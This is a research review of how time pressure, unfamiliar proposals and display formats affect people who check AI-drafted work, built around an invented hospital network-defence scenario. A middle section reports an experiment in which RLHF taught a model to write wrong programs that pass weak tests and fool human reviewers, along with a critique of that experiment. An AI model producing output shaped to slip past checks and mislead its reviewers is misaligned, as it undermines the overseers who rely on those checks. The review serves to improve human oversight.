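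*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports that reliance was higher in the overturned judgements alone, at 0.58 without the time limit and 0.65 with it. The experts don't seem to have felt less confident under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same group, gives their average confidence with AI as 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it. An organisation therefore can't count on hurried reviewers to notice that they are relying more on the machine.

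Experience helped somewhat. When Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands by years of practice, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up, about as much as the time limit raised it.

The engineer either approves the draft or doesn't, so a sign-off is more like the 25 per cent line than like the estimate. But many drafts also contain quantities, such as how many hospitals to disconnect and for how long. An engineer who changes those numbers in a hurry might stay too close to the AI's figures, as the pathologists did.

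### Seeing the advice first or answering first

An AI can show its recommendation immediately or only after the person has given an answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared the two approaches using logic puzzles about sick aliens. Participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out which medicine was best. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red at zero, but they could still answer after that.

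In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. In the table, "bad advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine.

| | Followed bad advice, no timer | Followed bad advice, timer | Average time with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 41% | 59% | 41 seconds |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 55 seconds |

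The timer made people much more likely to follow bad advice when they saw the AI's answer first. The increase was smaller and less certain among people who answered first. Under time pressure, overall accuracy was nearly the same in the two groups, at 0.74 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swaroop and colleagues therefore conclude that showing the AI's answer first is better when time is short, since it saves 14 seconds per puzzle.

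That conclusion depends on treating all mistakes alike. People who lean on an AI also follow its good advice more often, so an average can hide the harm from its bad advice. Some of the hurried participants' extra reliance was probably sensible, because people with no AI scored 0.66 without the timer and only 0.51 with it, while the AI alone scored 0.70. In the invented hospital example, though, approving a harmful draft is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, so it would be worth spending 14 seconds to catch more harmful drafts.

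Some people benefit more than others from answering before they see the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who often followed bad advice and those who did so less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the first group's accuracy was 55 per cent when they saw the AI's answer straight away and 70 per cent when they answered first. The other group did about equally well either way. The analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to follow bad advice was fairly stable from the first half of the session to the second, so an organisation might be able to identify in advance which reviewers need to be slowed down.

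A duty engineer can't compose a complete countermeasure before seeing the AI's draft, but could spend a minute writing down what to block and which services must keep running, then compare the draft with the list. This might bring some of the same benefit, if the engineer thinks of the scanners.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 participants each alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase their reliance on bad advice, but once people had worked under a timer, they stayed fast after it was removed. In a long emergency, an engineer who has hurried through several urgent drafts may also hurry through one that could have waited.

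### When a wrong answer costs money

An engineer defending a hospital has more at stake than someone solving puzzles about aliens, and this might make the engineer more careful. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used money to raise the stakes. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong for half of the 24 reviews.

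Every participant worked under three conditions. In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if given within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people slower but hardly more accurate. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice. Yet some of them became less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Extra care may have made little difference to accuracy because the task gave them so little information. People can tell these reviews apart only about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. An engineer with no information about the scanners is in a similar position, however much depends on the decision.

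The time limit hurt performance more, and how much depended on what came with the advice. When each piece of advice came with an explanation written by a chatbot, hurried participants became significantly worse at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. In signal detection terms, they lost sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. If they had simply trusted the AI more, they should have accepted more of its right advice. Some participants did say they just relied on the AI, though. One wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

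### Why the results conflict

Researchers still disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rice and colleagues (2008) that found time pressure increased reliance on automation, and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) that found it reduced reliance. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task.

One likely difference is when time runs out. People who see the machine's answer first and have no time to check it are likely to keep it, while people who decide first and have only a moment to reconsider are likely to keep their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues that fits this account. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise. Giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on their reliance on the AI, but less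 time to revise usually reduced it.

The effort of using the machine may also matter. Boussemart and colleagues' participants had to ask for the computer's plan, and some were too flustered to do so. Others had refused to use it from the start because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. A deadline can push people back to their own methods if using an aid takes effort, but if the machine's answer is already on the screen, accepting it is easiest.

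The effect of time pressure could depend on how difficult the task is. People have little reason to rely on a machine under time pressure if they can do the task quickly by themselves, but a strong reason if they can't. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the mixed results, though, because findings also vary in related research on anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number a person sees). Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which a time limit made people less able to move away from an AI's prediction of student performance, and another in which time pressure had no significant effect on how consumers judged prices.

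This explanation is plausible but not proven. If it is right, time pressure should increase engineers' reliance on drafted countermeasures, because the draft appears before the engineer has formed a view, the engineer has no alternative ready, and approving takes one click. What the system does when the timer runs out could strengthen or weaken the effect. If it applies the draft after ten minutes without a response, an engineer who is still checking has in effect approved the draft, whereas if it holds the draft, the same engineer has delayed it.

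### Cadets and the public

Trained people might be better at resisting bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

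In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages, like Rosbach and colleagues' 7 per cent, include trials in which the advice was right. When the analysis was limited to wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

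The cadets were no better at using correct advice. Both groups failed to follow it in about 45 per cent of trials, although that figure includes trials in which people kept their first answer because they were confident in it. If the same were true of engineers, training could raise the catch rate without lowering the wrong-rejection rate.

Kahn and colleagues also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent otherwise. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both conditions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and tested systems do ordinarily deserve more trust. But in the experiment, the description did not indicate whether the advice was right,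 because the researchers had assigned the description and the correctness of the advice at random. A reviewer who has learned to respect testing could similarly give too much weight to a verifier's pass when the draft's fault lies outside the specification.

Because of the random assignment, the survey gives good evidence that the description of the adviser changed what the cadets did, but much weaker evidence that military training made them more resistant to bad advice. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets also scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public. The analysis controlled for practice scores and general knowledge of AI, but it couldn't separate the effect of training from other differences between West Point cadets and the public. The survey also didn't test the effect of time pressure, since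 everyone had only a few seconds.

The survey can show even less about real command decisions. The cadets were students who spent about 12 minutes on a questionnaire and earned a little course credit for finishing it, whether or not their answers were right. An officer in combat may be able to ask for more information, works with other people, and has to follow standing procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that those procedures could themselves direct personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, which a survey of individuals working alone can't detect.

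### From ten seconds to ten minutes

The studies differ from the duty engineer's task in more than the length of the deadline.

| Study | Time allowed | How often the advice was wrong | Could people check it from what they saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds | Substantial errors on up to half of the images | Yes, by eye |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds | 40%, half of it merely second-best | Yes, by applying the rules |
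| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds | 50% | Barely |
| Kahn and colleagues | 7 or 10 seconds | About 50% | Yes, in the easier rounds |
| Boussemart and colleagues | 90 seconds to replan | Never invalid, usually not the best | Yes |

How much pressure a time limit creates depends on how long the task takes. Pathologists routinely estimate tumour cells at a glance, so a ten-second limit lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points when they worked alone. Tracing everything that depends on an old file-sharing service might take an engineer an hour, so an engineer with ten minutes could be under more pressure than a pathologist with ten seconds.

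People may not use all ten minutes either. Haduong and Smith's participants had 30 seconds to earn their bonus and took about 20. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer first took 41 seconds out of 60, though they had been told to treat as many aliens as possible. An engineer who used the same share of the time would finish a ten-minute review in less than seven minutes.

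The engineer is also likely to see bad advice much less often than participants did in most of these studies. The AI in those studies was wrong so often that participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas only 5 per cent of the drafts in the invented hospital example are harmful. According to the attention-based account of automation bias, people check a machine less as it proves reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer whose verifier has already removed most of the bad drafts will therefore probably resist a smaller share of bad advice than the laboratory participants did.

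Some differences favour the engineer, who can hold the draft, ask the AI for a narrower one or telephone a colleague. The participants in these experiments had none of those options. The engineer may also have years of experience, but none of it is with a countermeasure that an AI wrote a minute ago, whereas the pathologists were experienced at the exact task they were given.

Cummings and Guerlain's paper exercise comes closest to the scanner problem. The computer's ranking was wrong because its algorithm couldn't account for a piece of military intelligence. The students had that intelligence, but the wrong ranking still led more of them to choose the wrong missile. Unlike the students, the duty engineer would first have to find out the missing fact, which is that the scanners use the old service.

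## Experiments on judging unfamiliar or persuasive proposals

A reviewer can reject a sound proposal because it isn't what they would have done, or accept a faulty one because it looks right. The best evidence on the first mistake comes from experiments with air traffic controllers, and the best evidence on the second comes from people who check AI-written programs.

### Controllers who turned down their own solutions

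When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, an air traffic controller can usually solve the problem in several ways. Either aircraft can turn left or right, and controllers differ in what they prefer. Researchers can therefore offer a controller advice that would work well but isn't what that controller would have done.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment with 16 professional controllers, run as part of a European project called MUFASA. The controllers first resolved simulated conflicts by hand while the simulator recorded their solutions. Later they faced the same conflicts again, disguised so that they wouldn't recognise them, and a computer aid suggested a solution to each. Half of the suggestions were replays of the controllers' own earlier solutions, and the other half were adequate but different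 solutions from their colleagues. The controllers believed that a machine had produced all of them.

The controllers accepted their own kind of solution more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 suggestions based on their own solutions (23.8 per cent), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project.

If engineers rejected sound countermeasures that often, review would seldom be worth the delay. In the invented hospital example, raising the wrong-rejection rate from 5 to 24 per cent lifts the break-even catch rate from 29.5 to about 65 per cent. But engineers may be more reluctant than controllers to reject a workable proposal, because a controller can solve the conflict another way, while an engineer may have no other countermeasure to use.

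### Inconsistency, distrust or a poor display

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible explanations for the result of their first experiment, using nine Swedish trainees and five experienced controllers. The controllers in the first experiment might have been inconsistent, they might have distrusted the machine, or the display might not have let them see why a suggestion made sense.

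In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) measured consistency by giving all 14 controllers the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic scenarios. Two identical aircraft approached each other at right angles, so there was no obvious reason to turn one rather than the other. Eight of the 14 controllers turned each aircraft twice. The group was much more consistent in whether the turned aircraft passed behind or in front of the other. Seven controllers always sent it behind, four always sent it in front, and only three varied.

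Whether a suggestion counts as a controller's own therefore depends on what it copies. A replay might turn the same aircraft as before but not follow the habit behind that choice. In the original experiment, some suggestions were also exact copies while others were averages of several solutions, so some of the 61 rejections may have been of solutions the controller had never used in that exact form.

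To test for distrust, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that the advice came from a human controller, and in the other that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance could hardly differ between the sessions. They rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical.

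Two participants said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. This was reasonable, since the researchers had told everyone that each suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. It also means we can't tell whether these controllers judged the advice well. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have scored slightly better than they did.

The trainees tested the display and found the more detailed of two diagrams easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with either. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

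Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations, though 14 people are too few to confirm it. If it is correct, an engineer might reject a draft that they would have written themselves a week earlier. An engineer's disagreement with the AI would then be only weak evidence that something is wrong with the draft.

### Advice from a real machine

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the disguised replays with machine learning. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that 36 controllers took part. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report 34 and analyse data from 32, of whom 18 worked in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

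Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, the same controllers received three kinds of advice on two of those conflicts. One kind followed the controller's own habits, one followed the group's habits, and one came from a program that looked for the best solution regardless of anyone's habits. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a stable model of one person, so the researchers derived the personal advice by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions.

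The controllers didn't consistently prefer advice in their own style. They agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice in one Italian scenario, but less in one Swedish scenario. This seems to be partly because of the distance the advice left between the aircraft. The optimised advice aimed for 6.6 nautical miles in that Italian scenario and 10.5 in the Swedish one. In most comparisons, controllers whose usual margin was closer to the advice's target responded better to it.

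An engineer might likewise tolerate a strange method if it does well on the one or two things they care about most, such as how many hospitals lose their connection. This could make unfamiliar drafts easier to approve, but the engineer might also approve a draft that causes harm in some other way.

More explanation made no significant difference overall to how readily controllers accepted advice. Westin and colleagues had expected it to increase acceptance, but the trend was towards a decrease, perhaps because the extra detail made it easier for controllers to notice that the advice differed from their own preference. The researchers conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then accept it less often.

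Both projects recommend making automated advice more personal. The MUFASA follow-up suggests that a new system should start by imitating its user and move towards better solutions once the user trusts it. This looks risky for countermeasures. If drafts looked like an engineer's own work, the engineer would probably accept more of the harmful ones as well as more of the sound ones. The air traffic experiments can't show whether people would accept more harmful advice, because they studied how controllers responded to workable advice. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that a close match to the user's style doesn't guarantee quality and can reproduce human errors.

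### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Many AI systems learn from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain errors, the training can reward answers that contain them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on programs and on questions about long texts. In the programming experiment, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Some programs came from a small language model before this kind of training and some from the same model afterwards, and the students didn't know which was which.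 In the other experiment, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several thousand words long. The researchers trained one version of the answering model with general ratings of chatbot answers and another with ratings from this task.

| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
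| Questions, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Training hardly improved the programs, but the students approved 14 percentage points more of them. The share of wrong programs they caught fell from about 70 to 52 per cent. Nine of the ten students became less accurate, though with so few people the result is only just statistically significant.

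The students tried just as hard on the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 on each of the untrained model's, and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on tests and less on following the logic.

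This result is especially relevant to countermeasures because of how the model was trained to write programs. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The model therefore learned to pass a weak automatic check, and the students then applied much the same check by hand. An AI trained against a verifier could similarly learn to write drafts that get past both the verifier and a reviewer who thinks of the same tests.

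### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the question-answering experiment. During training, the software cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the text. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

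When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and used a newer language model, training with general ratings raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They didn't repeat the part in which people judged the answers, or rerun the training with task ratings.

The programming result holds up better. The software truncated about a third of the programming problems, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect on the students. Wen and colleagues replied that truncated inputs are common in practice and that a judge with little information resembles a hurried human. Even if that is true, an organisation that drafts countermeasures would presumably give its model the whole problem.

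Researchers still cite the original finding, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls it the closest earlier result to its own subject, but citations don't show that the result has been replicated. The experiment is good evidence that training against a weak check can make errors harder for people to find, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. The small models it used are also well out of date. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain could be easier or harder to spot.

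### Programs that passed their checks

A newer experiment is closer to the duty engineer's position, because its participants had to decide whether to trust work that had already passed an automatic check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. Two tasks had correct code, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Unlike the duty engineer, participants didn't have to decide within a few minutes.

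Participants readily noticed the failures that the checks exposed, but they fixed the defect in only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. The next table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
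| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in other ways. The biggest drop-off was between tasks where participants did some extra checking and tasks where they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, they did only general checks, such as repeating an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program, for example, was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

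A reviewer who can reject a draft doesn't need to repair it, so defects that participants recognised but failed to fix also count as caught here. By that measure, participants caught about 45 per cent of defects. The rate was about 33 per cent in the first half of the session and 57 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs turned out. An engineer in the middle of an attack won't have had that kind of feedback on the AI's recent drafts, so 33 per cent is the better guide. That is barely above the 29.5 per cent at which review breaks even in the invented example.

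Even 33 per cent may be too optimistic for a hurried engineer. Half of the programs that passed the checks were defective, so participants who looked carefully had a good chance of finding something. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. But these tasks involved single functions in short programs, and the duty engineer has about two minutes to check a change to five hospitals. The engineer does have much more reason to be careful, though. One participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had felt important.

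Participants usually didn't know when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Asking an engineer "Are you sure?" before sign-off would therefore do little to identify bad approvals. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't.

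An obvious failure may make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be misleading. If the effect is real, an engineer who has just seen the verifier reject one draft will check the next more carefully, but may stop doing so after a single sound draft.

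### Whether expertise carries over

In the Python experiment, participants who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A hospital group should therefore probably prefer a reviewer who knows its network to one who knows the AI tool.

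None of these experiments gave experts a proposal unlike anything they had seen before. The programming tasks were ordinary, and the controllers were advised to make ordinary turns. If experts judge quickly by recognising familiar situations, as Klein argued, they should lose much of their advantage when a draft resembles nothing they know.

Experts may keep another part of their expertise when a draft is unfamiliar. A programmer can find the refund defect in a program they have never seen by knowing that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. Similarly, if a draft switches off a service, an engineer who has never seen that countermeasure can still ask what used the service yesterday. This expertise depends on knowledge of the hospitals and should hold up better on an unfamiliar draft than a feeling that something looks wrong. This is a prediction that the Python results support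 only indirectly. Success also varied greatly with the defect, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

### Rejecting what one does not understand

Some of the Python participants approved code they couldn't follow. One relied on the tests and explained, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". Requiring reviewers to reject any draft they don't understand would prevent this. It might also have helped Wen and colleagues' students, since the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. The rule would also give the AI's developers a reason to make it write plainer drafts.

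With the invented losses of 100 for approving a harmful draft and 10 for rejecting a sound one, the rule makes sense if more than 1 in 11 confusing drafts, or about 9 per cent, are harmful. Of all the drafts that pass the verifier, 5 per cent are harmful, so confusing drafts would have to be nearly twice as likely to be harmful as the average. This is quite possible, but nobody knows whether it is true of AI-drafted countermeasures, and the answer would vary from one engineer to another.

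The answer also depends on what the engineer can do instead. If a prepared countermeasure would work almost as well, the loss from rejecting a sound draft might be only 2, and rejection would be the better choice whenever the chance of harm was above 2 per cent. The engineer should then reject even an average draft unless there is a positive reason to trust it. If the attack will destroy patient records and there is no fallback, that loss might be 100, and the rule would be reasonable only if more than half of all confusing drafts were harmful.

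A more serious weakness is that people can understand every line of a draft and still miss what it will do. The rule would let the hospital group's draft through because it is short and plain.

It may be better to insist on understanding the draft's effects. Cocchioni and colleagues report that air traffic controllers who are short of time would generally rather take any workable solution than study how it was produced, and suggest that the resulting distance between the aircraft is all the information they need. Firewalls have no single number like that, and the nearest equivalent would be a list of the machines that will lose a connection, together with a tested way to restore them. An engineer who can't get that information has a good reason to hold the draft, even if the code is clear.

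If only the method is unclear, the engineer can ask the AI for a simpler version before giving up on the idea. The AI could probably write one quickly, but the verifier would have to check the new version, and the engineer would have to read it from the beginning with less of the ten minutes left.

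## Experiments on how the draft is shown

An AI can present a draft to the engineer with the full record of the steps it took, a flowchart of those steps, a summary with links to the evidence, or a list of what the draft has to achieve and what the AI assumed. It can also argue for the draft in a paragraph, or recommend it without giving reasons. In the experiments that compare these displays, people checked tasks an AI had done on the web, screened proposals or solved puzzles.

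### Checking a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants saw the full record, which consisted of the agent's plan, a description of every action, and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer. In six of the 12, the agent hadn't found the youth price and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

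The second study tried three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes and arrows. The summary described the answer in text, with links to the screenshots that supported it. The third display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants then judged whether finished answers were right.

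| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. The hospital group's draft would also look reasonable in a flowchart, even though the radiologists would lose their images. The AI detected the traffic, identified the service, wrote a rule to block it and ran the verifier, and each of those steps makes sense.

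The ranking is weak evidence, because each display came with its own tasks and only two of those tasks had wrong answers. One well-hidden error could have put the flowchart last. The times include thinking aloud and typing an answer, so a silent reviewer would be faster, but nine minutes is still nearly all of the ten minutes the duty engineer has.

### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

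The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants used the full record for some tasks and an improved display for others, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two. The improved display kept the record but added a panel of requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted evidence. With each display, participants judged four answers, two of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.

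| | Full record | Improved display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is an effect size, which expresses a difference relative to how much individual results vary:

g = (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

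The standard deviation measures the typical spread of the results. For the time taken to catch an error, dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67. The correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate effects, brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels don't measure practical importance, but 41 seconds is about a sixth of the four minutes the duty engineer has to read and check the draft.

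Catching wrong answers matters more for a reviewer than overall accuracy. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) whether they saw the full record or the improved display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the full record and none with the improved display.

With so few wrong answers, a real difference of 25 percentage points in the catch rate could easily have gone unnoticed. An experiment would need about 300 wrong answers per display to reliably detect an improvement from 54 to 65 per cent.

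The other two effects are also uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved runs from roughly −1.54 to 0.12, so it includes zero. The interval for the effect on people's confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which is from almost nothing to very large. Each comparison also uses only some of the judgements, either those in which people caught an error or those in which they missed one. People may have caught different errors with each display, and some errors take longer to find. Across all the answers, the improved display saved only 12 seconds on average.

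The rise in misplaced confidence is still worth taking seriously because it has a plausible cause. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, and they suspect that the green ticks reassured people. If a hospital group copied this display, its engineer could miss the scanners just as often but feel surer about approving the draft.

### Written reasons

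AI systems often give reasons for their recommendations in fluent prose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested how such reasons affected 228 people who screened 48 real proposals from a global health competition. The researchers compared screening without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a written rationale.

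Over 3,002 decisions, people followed the AI more often when it gave a rationale, but their decisions were no better than with the bare recommendation. In that version of the paper, both forms of AI advice led to better screening than no AI. In a newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only bare recommendations improved decisions. Recommendations with a rationale did not, because people followed too much of the AI's advice to reject and turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed.

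*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that when the AI marked a proposal as failing on a matter of judgement, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Giving reasons made no significant difference when the AI marked a proposal as failing a factual criterion. The 72 experts were no more resistant than the other 156 screeners.

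The rationales also made no significant difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal. A drafted countermeasure is a recommendation to go ahead, so a rationale might sway the duty engineer less than it swayed the screeners.

But in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), written explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more, whether the AI was right or wrong, and had no significant effect on accuracy. The 320 participants predicted from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The more persuasive explanations may also have made people slower and worse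 at telling right predictions from wrong ones, although that analysis was exploratory.

Reviewers might catch more mistakes if they see only the probability that the AI is right, rather than an explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. In the invented hospital example, where review breaks even at 29.5 per cent, the first rate would be too low and the second high enough. However, the researchers' revised paper reports that the differences between the displays tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and concludes that no single kind of support works everywhere.

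### Explanations that make checking easier

Other experiments have found that explanations help people catch mistakes. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different weights. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

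The researchers tested partial explanations in the hope that people would think harder if they had to work out the rest. People who saw a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but those who saw the full explanation did better still. An organisation therefore shouldn't hide useful information from its engineers to make them think.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, offer a way to reconcile these results with the studies of written reasons. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake affected how often people accepted wrong answers. On this view, an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier.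 The studies used mazes, and Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance. This fits the argument, since following written directions through a maze is nearly as much work as solving it.

People can check a shortest path or a spelling correction for themselves, but an argument about why a student will probably fail gives them almost nothing to check. The explanation "this rule blocks the service that the malware uses" is true but doesn't help the duty engineer with the scanners. A list of the machines that used the service this week would let the engineer read in a minute what would otherwise take an hour to find.

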